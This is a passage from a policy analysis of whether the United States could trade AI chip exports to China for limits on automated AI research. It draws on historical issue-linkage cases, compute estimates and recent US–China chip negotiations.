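In these cases, deals did worse when the giver could stop the benefit, even though the theory of tranches favours such benefits. Washington could withhold satellite licences or restore sanctions simply by deciding to, and both deals went badly. The benefit in the Russian deal became hard to withdraw, and nuclear suppliers could never take back the training they had given, yet those two deals lasted longer.

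This may be partly coincidence, because most NPT members did not want a bomb anyway and Russia badly needed money. But benefits that were easy to withdraw were also withdrawn for reasons that had little to do with cheating. Congress restricted satellite exports largely because of what American companies had done, and Trump left the Iran deal while Iran was complying. The threat to withdraw benefits deters cheating only if the recipient expects to keep them if it complies.

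Countries were more likely to keep commitments that could be counted. China stopped selling whole missiles but not parts, North Korea froze the reactors that inspectors could see while it worked on enrichment elsewhere, and Iran kept to limits stated in kilograms and centrifuges. The Russian deal is an exception, because know-how is very hard to count and the transfer still stopped. It may have helped that teaching another country to build an engine takes years of visible contact between two organisations. Exact limits made it easy to see that Iran was complying, but they did not keep an American president from leaving the deal.

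Weak support in Washington damaged the deals with North Korea and Iran, and eventually the satellite deal. The Senate, by contrast, had approved the NPT by a large majority. Russia again fits this pattern less well, because the speaker of its parliament called the cancellation of the Indian contract "a national disgrace" and opposition parties attacked it. President Yeltsin dissolved that parliament two months later, for other reasons, and then used tanks against it. The U.S. House had come within one vote of cancelling the space station in June 1993. Support for the station strengthened after Russia joined, as contractors and NASA came to rely on the partnership.

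A chip deal might gain support once American companies were earning money from it, but that support might not be enough to protect it. Satellite makers had earned money from Chinese launches for years, and Congress still tightened the rules within six months of the first newspaper reports about Loral and Hughes.

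## Trade talks and statistical tests of linkage

Political scientists have tried to estimate the effect of linking issues by comparing many negotiations with and without a linked offer. They need many cases because a single deal can't show what would have happened if the parties had negotiated each issue separately. The main studies cover military alliances and farm trade, which aren't much like a chip deal but provide more cases to compare than arms control does.

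### Trade offers in alliance talks

Poast tested whether offers of trade cooperation helped European states form military alliances between 1860 and 1945. Governments usually negotiate trade and alliances separately, so a trade offer in alliance talks is fairly clearly a deliberate attempt to link the two.

Databases of treaties normally leave out the talks that failed, and without the failures nobody can tell whether a tactic works. Poast searched diplomatic histories for failed talks and added them to an existing database of alliances. The combined data go back to 1815 and cover 308 negotiations, of which 181 ended in an alliance and 127 did not.

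Poast then used matching, which pairs each negotiation that included a trade offer with a similar one that didn't, and compares how often the two groups reached agreement. Poast matched negotiations on factors such as the size of the smallest army among the participants, whether they shared borders and whether a major crisis was near. Poast's doctoral dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, estimates that a linked offer raised the chance of agreement by 36 percentage points, so talks with a 50 per cent chance of success would have an 86 per cent chance with such an offer.

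The true effect is probably smaller. Historians may not record a trade offer that came to nothing, and the data would then count that negotiation as a failure without linkage. In a follow-up article, *Issue linkage and international cooperation*, Poast (2013) reported that the effect could be at most 23 points after allowing for such gaps. Only 12 of the 308 negotiations included a trade offer, and another 8 included an offer of aid, so a few unusual cases could also change the estimate a lot.

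The same article found no positive effect for 1815 to 1859. In that period a trade offer seemed to lower the chance of agreement by 51 percentage points, though Poast warns that the sample is small. Poast thinks this is because many European governments did not see freer trade as a favour until Britain and France signed a free trade treaty in 1860. Richard Cobden, who negotiated that treaty for Britain, had said years earlier that foreigners were so suspicious of English motives that urging free trade on them only helped their protectionists.

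Chinese officials could be just as suspicious of American chips. If they think Washington sells chips to keep China from making its own, an offer to sell more might strengthen the people in Beijing who want to buy only Chinese ones. That could weaken the US bargaining position, since a chip concession has value only while China wants the chips.

Negotiators also choose when to make a linked offer. If they add trade terms once an alliance is nearly settled, linkage looks more useful than it is, because the agreement would have happened anyway. If they add them to rescue failing talks, it looks less useful than it is. Matching can't correct for this unless the researcher can measure how close the parties already were.

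Poast (2013) also examined whether linkage helps agreements last. *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* studies buffer states, which lie between two rivals, as Poland did between the world wars. Allies have good reason to abandon them, because defending them is likely to mean war. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer opportunistic violations of the alliance terms, fewer attacks by outsiders, and less invasion and occupation than other buffer states. Poast argues that if linkage works in this hard case, it should work in nearly any context.

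That conclusion seems too strong. Sceptics of linkage argue that governments add issues mainly to agreements they already expected to reach, so the trade provisions may reflect existing commitment rather than create it. In addition, allies benefit when trade makes their partner richer and stronger, whereas a chip seller would strengthen a rival.

### Farm talks and the exporters' lobby

Christina Davis's *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (2001) studies American efforts to open farm markets in Japan and the European Union between 1970 and 1999. The data cover 156 negotiations with Japan and 114 with the EU, usually about a single product such as beef or walnuts.

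Davis scored each negotiation from 0 to 3 for how firmly it tied farm products to trade in industrial goods or services. Talks about farm products alone scored 0, and loose talks across several sectors scored 1. The Tokyo Round of world trade talks (1973–79) scored 2, because it covered many sectors but let countries choose which agreements to sign. The Uruguay Round (1986–94) scored 3, because countries had to accept or reject the whole package. Davis then graded the outcomes as no, minor or major liberalisation and used a regression to estimate how much each factor mattered with the others held constant.

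The table shows the estimated change, in percentage points, in the chance of major liberalisation.

| | Japan | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Strong link to other sectors | +70 | +41 |
| Formal legal complaint settled early | No clear effect | +24 |
| Ruling that the policy broke trade rules | +66 | No clear effect |
| Strongest American threat | +38 | No clear effect |

Only the strong link had a large effect on both. Threats worked on Japan mainly when its governing party, the Liberal Democrats, felt secure. Faced with a specific American threat, a government holding 60 per cent of seats in the lower house had a 74 per cent chance of making a major concession, compared with a 15 per cent chance for one holding 40 per cent. Davis's explanation is that a weak government couldn't risk angering farmers by giving in to foreign pressure. The effect of linkage did not depend on the party's strength.

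*International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (Davis 2004) again found that linkage encouraged liberalisation, and used case studies to show how. Farmers always had a strong reason to lobby against imports, while carmakers and electronics firms had little reason to care about rice. Package deals gave these firms a reason to care, because they could get better access to foreign markets only if their government also made concessions on farming.

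This happened in Japan after December 1991, when the head of the world trade body put every part of the Uruguay Round into one draft agreement. Japan's exporters endorsed the draft at once and urged their government to be more flexible on agriculture. Two years later Japan ended its ban on rice imports. In 1998, by contrast, Asia-Pacific trade talks let each country decide which parts to accept. Japanese business stayed largely silent, and the government refused even a small concession on fish.

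The statistical evidence is weaker than the number of cases suggests, because most of the strongly linked cases (about 21 with Japan and 26 with the EU) came from the Uruguay Round. Davis counted each product separately, but they all belonged to one negotiation, so the effect of anything else unusual about that round could be mistaken for an effect of linkage. For example, the United States offered to cut protection for its own farmers in the Uruguay Round, which it had not done in the Tokyo Round. Japan and Europe may have responded partly to that offer. If so, the result is evidence about limits that bind both sides as well as about linkage.

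#### Who would lobby for a chip deal?

For Davis's mechanism to work in China, some Chinese companies would have to want imported chips enough to argue for research limits. The most likely are companies that use AI heavily but don't develop the strongest models, such as carmakers and banks. It is less clear whether the largest potential customers would do the same. Alibaba, for example, would benefit from the chips because it rents out computing power, but the limits would restrict it because it also trains its own models.

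Japan's farmers and exporters were different groups, and the package set one against the other. A company that would both gain from the chips and be bound by the limits may lobby for the chips without the limits. Huawei and other Chinese chip designers would probably oppose the chip imports, much as Japanese farmers opposed foreign rice. Chinese companies also have less freedom than Japanese ones to campaign publicly for policy changes.

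In the United States, the obvious exporter is Nvidia. If its sales to China depended on American laboratories accepting limits too, it would have a reason to support those limits, although those laboratories and their cloud providers are among its best customers. It would still prefer to sell without conditions, and would campaign for the deal only if it believed it could not get the sales otherwise. Every licence Washington grants outside a deal, as it did for the H200, weakens that belief.

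Buying chips might make China a stronger opponent in the next round of talks, which buying more American beef did not do for Japan. Davis's results therefore help explain how a government gets a painful agreement past opponents at home, but they can't show whether a seller would be wise to make such an agreement.

### Textiles and Okinawa, 1969–72

In November 1969 President Nixon and Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, agreed to work towards returning Okinawa to Japan in 1972. Nixon had promised in his election campaign to limit textile imports from Japan, and according to Time, he understood that Sato would accept limits on synthetic textiles in return for Okinawa.

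The two leaders kept the textile promise secret. The U.S. State Department's *Briefing Paper Prepared for President Nixon* contains Nixon's instructions for the meeting, which called for an international textile agreement by the end of March or April 1970, with "utmost assistance" from Japan. Sato had also agreed to settle the dispute between the two countries by the end of 1969, but he missed that deadline. The Japan Times' *Sato eyed secret talks to resolve U.S. textiles row* (2011) describes a March 1970 document in which Sato told a Japanese diplomat in Washington to find "a way of sneaking off behind the scenes" to meet Henry Kissinger.

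Japan's textile makers and its trade ministry resisted the limits, and Sato could not tell them that the limits were part of a deal over Okinawa, because he was publicly denying any such deal. Historians at the U.S. State Department note that even the relevant cabinet secretaries did not always understand what the two governments were doing through private channels. In Davis's farm talks, linkage worked because exporters knew what they stood to gain, but a secret link can't win anyone over that way. A leader who privately promised to limit AI research would have the same trouble, since the laboratories would have to change their work without knowing what the country was getting in return.

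Japan accepted the limits it had promised in October 1971, almost two years late and after Nixon threatened to impose import quotas under a wartime law. The United States returned Okinawa on schedule in May 1972. Nixon could not easily have kept Okinawa as a penalty, because he had announced its return and going back on it would have endangered Japanese cooperation over American bases. Japanese critics said that Sato had sold thread to buy rope, a pun on the last part of Okinawa's name.

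The delay also harmed relations on other matters. In July 1971 Nixon announced that he would visit China, which stunned the Japanese government. According to the National Security Archive, Kissinger had suggested warning Sato a day ahead, but Nixon vetoed the idea. The British journalist Henry Brandon, who interviewed Nixon and Kissinger, wrote that Nixon had deliberately insulted Sato because of the broken textile promise. Both men approved Brandon's book before publication.

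Musgrave found that Nixon and Kissinger resisted every attempt to tie trade to security with Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea, even though all three posed a similar threat to the American textile industry and the United States had similar leverage over them. Musgrave argues that presidents link issues when it suits their own political interests, and that their power to keep issues apart may matter more than their power to link them. Such choices make linked offers hard to study statistically, because the cases where leaders choose linkage differ from those where they avoid it.

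### China's trade status and human rights, 1993–94

Under the Jackson–Vanik amendment, China kept its normal tariff rates only if the American president renewed them every year. After the Beijing killings of 1989, Congress twice passed bills to attach human rights conditions to renewal, and President Bush vetoed both. Clinton criticised Bush over China in the 1992 election campaign. In May 1993, as president, he ordered that renewal the following year depend on China's conduct.

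China had to meet two firm conditions, on free emigration and on exports made by prisoners. It also had to make "overall significant progress" in several other areas, including political prisoners, Tibet and foreign broadcasts.

Beijing never agreed to these terms. It released a few well-known prisoners, but the police detained dissidents around the time Secretary of State Warren Christopher visited in March 1994. Christopher later judged that China had met the two firm conditions. On 26 May Clinton acknowledged that China had not made overall significant progress on the rest, but he renewed its trade status anyway and ended the link.

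Clinton dropped his threat because carrying it out would have been very expensive. China was selling more than $30 billion of goods a year to the United States, and higher tariffs would have hurt American importers as well as Chinese factories. China would probably have retaliated against companies such as Boeing. Economic officials in Clinton's administration argued openly against the link, so Chinese leaders could see that he might back down. Chinese leaders also saw some of the demands as a danger to their rule, so they were more willing to risk even a large loss of trade.

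Exporters lobbied hard in this case too, but against the link. Japanese exporters in the Uruguay Round could get better access abroad only if their government met the farm demands. American exporters already had access to China, and Clinton's conditions put it at risk, so the easiest way to protect their sales was to persuade Washington to drop the conditions.

Nvidia could at first support linking chip exports to limits on AI research, because it would gain if China accepted the limits. After the first delivery, it could turn against the link, because any finding that China had broken the limits would threaten its sales.

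### Kyoto and the WTO, 2004

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited greenhouse gas emissions from industrialised countries. It could not take effect until enough of them had ratified it to account for 55 per cent of the group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States rejected the treaty in 2001, the other supporters could not reach that level without Russia. By 2004 they had about 44 per cent, and Russia would add 17.

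The European Union badly wanted the Kyoto Protocol to take effect. Russia wanted to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), which required the consent of existing members, including the EU. The two concluded their talks on Russian membership in May 2004. The EU had said that Russia's low domestic gas prices subsidised Russian industry, but it settled for a gradual rise in those prices. No published text tied the trade agreement to Kyoto, but President Putin said that the EU had met Russia halfway on the WTO and that this would help Russia's attitude to the climate treaty.

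Russia ratified the protocol that November, and it took effect in February 2005. The EU kept its side of the deal by continuing to support Russia's WTO membership. But the EU could deliver only its own consent, and Russia still had to satisfy other members, including Georgia, with which it fought a war in 2008, and the United States. Russia did not join until August 2012. Washington would have a similar problem if it offered China memory chips or chipmaking equipment that U.S. allies produce.

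Russia found this promise easy to keep. Its emissions had fallen by about a third since 1990, as Soviet industry collapsed, and its target for 2008–12 was to stay at the 1990 level, so it did not have to cut anything and could sell its unused allowances to other countries. The EU could easily check whether Russia had ratified, and the treaty could take effect as soon as it did. Russia might have ratified without the trade deal, since it stood to gain from selling allowances, but the prospect of WTO membership gave Putin a good reason to stop delaying.

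A loose research trigger could be just as easy to accept. A state far below the agreed level could sign, receive its chips and continue its research as before. The EU was willing to make concessions for a promise like that because Russia's signature brought the limits into force for everyone else. A chip seller, by contrast, would be exchanging chips for the buyer's own restraint, and would get very little of it until the buyer came close to the trigger.

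## Measurements of the compute lead and the price of a chip concession

A government that allows chip sales in exchange for a promise to limit automated AI research needs to know how much the chips would strengthen the buyer. By May 2026 the United States had reportedly cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to a combined 750,000 Nvidia H200s. That many chips would equal about ten months' output from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, but only about twelve days' output from Nvidia. Washington could therefore offer Beijing something of great value while giving up rather little, which is necessary for a deal that trades chips for research limits. The estimates behind this comparison are rough, especially for China.

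### What each chip can do

Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic (a low-precision kind common in AI) by that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The table combines Nvidia's published specifications with figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, and from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

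| Chip | Processing power (H100 = 1) | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory speed (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 96 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1 | 141 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 2.5 | up to 192 | 8.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 128 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 0.5 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | up to 144 | 4.0 |

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the American export limit, and Huawei's best chips now have much more processing power. The H200 is a much bigger concession. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculated in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that loosening the rules would cut the gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. That is a factor of 6.7, which is also the ratio of an H200's processing power to an H20's.

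Huawei's 950 series is slower in 8-bit arithmetic than the 910C, its best chip of 2025. The 910C relied on processors made in Taiwan and memory from South Korea, while the 950 depends much more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the 950's processors smaller because large ones made by SMIC too often have defects. Huawei tries to compensate by connecting more chips, and plans systems of 8,192 chips for late 2026 and 15,488 for late 2027. Its software is also less mature than Nvidia's, so the real gap is probably wider than the table shows.

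H100-equivalents leave out memory, which matters most for inference (running a finished model). ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at inference, despite its low processing power. Running automated researchers is inference, so H100-equivalents probably understate what an H20 or an H200 would add to automated research.

### How much compute each country has

The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70 per cent of the total, or about 14 million. Google alone had about 5 million. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, but that figure excludes smuggled chips and chips they rented abroad.

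A later count from customs records, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, gives China a larger share. It finds that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. ChinaTalk puts China's share at about 14 per cent, counting every source of compute it can find, including rentals.

| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
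|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented overseas | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk analyst made an estimate from what Chinese models would need for training and daily use, and also got about 2.8 million. The two analysts compared results only after finishing, which makes their agreement more reassuring, but ChinaTalk says it would be surprised if the figure were very accurate.

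Rented chips are the largest and least certain item. Many are in new data centres in Southeast Asia, including a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use them for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over such a long distance. This seems overstated, since a training run mainly needs fast connections between the chips inside the data centre.

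Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate for smuggling of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two methods. The first adds up known cases of diverted chips, such as the $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips that employees of the server maker Supermicro are charged with diverting. These cases total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI scales up to account for undetected smuggling. Nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected, so Epoch AI allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. The second method multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the amount each one handles.

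Trade statistics offer some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Most of the apparent discrepancy between official Chinese data and these estimates may come from the unit of measurement. China AI Dispatch's *The Dark Pool* cites a ministry figure of 1,882 exaflops and argues that Western researchers are missing a lot of Chinese compute. An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. If the ministry counts 16-bit operations, as Chinese statistics on AI computing usually do, its figure equals about 1.9 million H100s. That is close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China, which leaves out overseas rentals. Western counts of individual sites do miss a lot, however. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat data on Chinese AI clusters as a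 lower bound because the data cover only verified systems.

### What China can make for itself

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal in computing power to 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei would therefore produce a quarter as many chips but less than 4 per cent as much computing power. Shipments of Google's own chips added another 2 million H100-equivalents to the American total in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

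The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, also arrived at 4 per cent for 2026, even assuming Huawei would make two million chips. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire, who worked on AI policy towards China in the Biden White House, puts China's output at about 2 per cent of American firms' computing power. This share may be lower because McGuire compares China with all American firms.

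Other Chinese designers, such as Alibaba and Cambricon, add to Huawei's output. In ChinaTalk's count, Huawei accounts for 78 per cent of the compute from Chinese-made chips. If that share holds in 2026, China will make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in total.

High-bandwidth memory is the main constraint on Huawei. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign memory stacks before the United States restricted them in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year will use high-bandwidth memory made in China. The 950PRs, which make up half of the total, probably use a slower kind of memory.

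Processors are easier for China to make than high-bandwidth memory. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that SMIC could make enough processors for tens of millions of Ascend chips a year if it used all its advanced capacity for Huawei. Selling China only the memory in the 750,000 H200s might therefore provide nearly three-quarters of the processing power of selling it the finished chips. The H200s would contain about 106 million gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. With the same amount of suitable memory, Huawei could build 1.1 million of its 96-gigabyte 950DTs, equivalent to 550,000 H100s.

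### What 750,000 H200s would add

The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reported the limit of 75,000 chips per company. An H200 has the same processing power as an H100, so the ten companies' full allowances total 750,000 H100-equivalents. The table's estimate for OpenAI also comes from Epoch AI, which based it on the electric power of OpenAI's data centres.

| Compared with | H100-equivalents | 750,000 H200s as a share |
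|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 | 85% |
| OpenAI's compute | 1.7 million | 44% |
| All compute available to China | 2.8 million | 27% |
| Google's holdings, end of 2025 | 5 million | 15% |
| Holdings of the five American companies, end of 2025 | 14 million | 5% |
| Nvidia's output in 2026 | 23 million | 3% |

The sale would reduce the American lead from about 5 to 1 (14 million against 2.8 million) to about 4 to 1. These figures count some chips twice, because Chinese companies rent part of their compute from American companies.

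The ratio can be converted into a time lag. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If total compute grows at that rate, a country behind by a factor of *r* needs ln(*r*)/ln(2.5) years to reach the leader's present level. With *r* = 5, that is 1.76 years, or 21 months. On this measure, the sale would shorten the lead by about three months, to 18 months.

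The US approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China from December 2025 to May 2026, according to a House Foreign Affairs Committee count reported in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Tencent's share was 150,000, twice the reported limit. If each chip was roughly equal to an H100, the approvals matched Huawei's total output for 2026.

Far fewer than 750,000 chips arrived. *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by August. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter and then stopped shipping them. If an H200 costs about $27,000, that is roughly 90,000 chips, or an eighth of the 750,000.

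Some of the licensed chips may never enter China. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each company's allowance has to stay outside the mainland. Chips in a Malaysian data centre can do much the same work, but the host government could shut the data centre down if a deal collapsed, so the concession would be less permanent than a shipment to Shanghai.

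Selling to China can also leave fewer chips for American buyers. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, notes that Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s for China by early March. While waiting for Beijing's import approvals, Nvidia moved production capacity to newer chips for American customers. As long as American companies can't get all the chips they want, a chip concession may slow them down as well as speed up their Chinese rivals.

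Counting every licensed chip as added computing power could overstate China's gain, because some buyers would otherwise have used smuggled or rented chips. These buyers would still save money, since smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than the difference in compute suggests. McGuire put the gap at eight months in May 2026, and TIME reported an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models had lagged by seven months on average. In October, Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. In December, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models.

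These estimates measure different things. McGuire compares two countries, while Raschka compares one downloadable model with closed ones, using scores from a broad set of tests. A model can also be close to the leaders on general tests but further behind in a specialised skill such as hacking. The estimates also depend on their date, because the gap widens whenever an American company releases a stronger model and narrows when a Chinese company responds.

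For a research trigger, the models that companies use internally matter more than the ones they sell. The leading American companies have stronger models that they have not released, so the true gap may be longer than three months. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, but outsiders can't compare them with the American ones.

McGuire predicts that much tighter export controls could widen the gap from eight months to 18 or 24. He gives no calculation, but the compute figures allow a rough check. Smuggled and rented compute makes up about half of China's total. If tighter controls removed all of it, American compute would go from five times China's to about ten times, and China's lag in compute would grow from 21 months to about 31. If China's models also fell behind by another ten months, the eight-month gap would grow to 18 months, the lower end of McGuire's forecast.

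But both assumptions favour the forecast. Tighter controls could stop new smuggling but couldn't recover chips already in China. If model capabilities closely followed compute, Chinese models would already be 21 months behind, rather than three to eight.

Chinese developers seem to compensate for having less compute by using efficient methods and by training on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. Tighter chip controls would not directly stop either one, and a shortage of chips gives developers more reason to use compute efficiently.

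How well China could manage with its own chips is less clear. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. But Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Controls that actually cut off foreign compute would probably widen the gap, but a forecast of a two-year gap assumes that China's workarounds will become much less effective than they have been so far.

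### Why chips matter more when AI does the research

AI developers already use a lot of their chips for research. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that most of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 went to research and development, and that the final training runs of released models accounted for a minority of that R&D spending. Automating research adds another use for chips, because the AI systems doing the research also run on them.

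How much faster research could go depends on whether additional researchers can make up for a shortage of compute for experiments. Economists represent this with a formula in which *K* is compute for experiments, *L* is research labour, human or artificial, and *R* is the rate of progress:

*R* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) describes how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = −1, the inputs replace each other poorly. If *K* and *L* both start at 1, even an unlimited number of researchers could only double the rate of progress, because they would be waiting for experiments to finish. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes *R* = √(*KL*), and a hundred times as many researchers would make progress ten times as fast.

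Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour can replace compute in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model implied that it could do so fairly easily. When they allowed for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced AI models, they found that labour could hardly replace compute at all. Four companies are too few to settle which result is right, and the data come from a period when people did nearly all the research.

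*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach and colleagues (2025), gives some reason to expect compute to be a bottleneck. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested important innovations from those years in small experiments and found that they accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Much of the rest came from methods whose advantage grows with scale, above all the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers with little compute might therefore miss the most valuable ideas, which look unimpressive in small tests.

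Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought argued in 2025 that a shortage of compute might not slow automated AI research for some time. Very capable AI researchers could learn more from each chip by choosing better experiments, running smaller ones and stopping failing ones early, although Gundlach's results suggest a limit to how small useful experiments can be.

Full automation makes chips more valuable whichever side is right about ρ. In the example of 750,000 H200s, China's compute rises by 27 per cent. While people do the research, the shipment increases *K* but leaves *L* unchanged, and the formula gives 12 per cent faster progress if ρ = −1, or 13 per cent if ρ is close to 0. If AI systems do all the research, the extra chips can increase *K* and *L* together, so progress is 27 per cent faster in both cases. Automation would therefore roughly double both the shipment's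 value to the buyer's research and the seller's cause for concern.

Companies use most of their chips for work other than automated research, and ten firms with 75,000 chips each are weaker than one firm with all 750,000. One firm's allowance is about 4 per cent of OpenAI's compute and close to the capacity of a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts at 81,000 H100-equivalents. Beijing could make a chip concession much more useful for automated research by getting companies to pool their chips, so a seller should consider who receives the chips as well as how many it sells.

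### How the price changes over time

A fixed number of H200s quickly becomes a smaller concession. The total computing power of newly sold chips doubles about every nine months, so a shipment's share of new supply halves in that time. Nvidia is selling more chips, and each generation is faster. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubles about every 1.43 years.

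Older chips may lose value even faster for automated research. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents, accounting for memory and connections between chips, grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw processing power grew 2.6 times.

A chip concession's value to China depends on what China can make at home. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates. The 2028 figure for Huawei assumes it uses only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, and the 2030 figure assumes an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production.

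| Year | Nvidia's output (H100-equivalents) | Huawei's output (H100-equivalents) | 750,000 H200s as a share of Huawei's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 23 million | 880,000 | 85% |
| 2028 | nearly 100 million | about 1 million | about 75% |
| 2030 | no estimate | 12–18 million | 4–6% |

Huawei's output could fall in 2027, after the foreign memory runs out and before Chinese factories can replace it. In that case, China would need imported chips most in the next two years or so, and offering them in exchange for limits on automated AI research would be most effective then. By 2030, the same offer might interest Beijing very little. If memory production grows more slowly than in the optimistic scenario, Washington would keep its leverage for longer.

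A buyer that expected its chips to become outdated would ask for a share of new production instead of a fixed number. The 750,000 chips in 2026 were roughly three per cent of Nvidia's output. The same share in 2028 would be about 3 million H100-equivalents, three times what Huawei could make with Chinese memory. Selling a share would keep the threat to stop supply effective, but would also commit the United States to much larger sales just as automated research might be making each chip more valuable.

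Washington therefore has a reason to settle the trigger early, while China is short of chips and before AI systems do most of the research. Beijing's best timing depends on whether it expects Chinese memory to catch up before research is largely automated. If memory catches up first, Beijing can wait and accept fewer limits in return for chips. If automation comes first, waiting would leave China with about a fifth of the United States' compute when compute matters most.

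## How chip controls were bargained over between the United States and China, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024 the United States has banned chip sales to China, allowed them again, charged for them and restricted them in new ways, often during negotiations. China has responded with controls on minerals that American factories need. The two governments have also discussed AI risk, sometimes in the same week as a dispute over chips. Both had many chances to propose exchanging chips for limits on AI.

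### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation brought technical experts to discuss the risks of advanced systems. The Chinese delegation, led by the head of the foreign ministry's North America department, raised American export controls. US officials had told reporters beforehand that the controls were not negotiable.

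Although one side wanted to talk about risk and the other about chips, Washington had ruled out in advance trading concessions on one issue for concessions on the other, and Beijing is not known to have offered anything in return for looser controls. Chinese officials complain about export controls at most meetings with Americans, but that doesn't show what they would give up to have the controls removed. The two governments held no second round of talks while Biden was president.

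Biden and Xi did reach one agreement about AI in 2024. Meeting in Lima on 16 November, they affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Two weeks later the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, and the next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Neither government withdrew the nuclear statement, which had required them to give up very little because neither was planning to let AI make that decision.

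### Chips and rare earths, 2025

President Trump's tariffs of April 2025 started a trade war in which both countries also used export controls. China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them, which go into cars, aircraft and weapons. Less than two weeks later, the United States told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell even the weaker H20 to China. Sales stopped, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion loss on unsold chips and on supplies it had promised to buy.

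The two countries agreed on a tariff truce in May, but Washington soon complained that rare earths were arriving too slowly and halted sales of chip design software and several other goods to China. After talks in London in June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the outcome as an exchange. Futurism's *Heaven and Earth* quotes him as saying that China would "deliver rare earths to us" and "we'll take down our countermeasures". The United States lifted the software restrictions within days.

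In July Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to license the H20 again. Lutnick said the administration had put the chip into the trade deal with the magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it a negotiating chip used in the talks. But in June Bessent had denied any exchange of chips for rare earths, and China's commerce ministry said Washington had approved the sales on its own initiative. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also met Trump a few days before the announcement. The evidence of an exchange is therefore stronger for the design software than for the H20.

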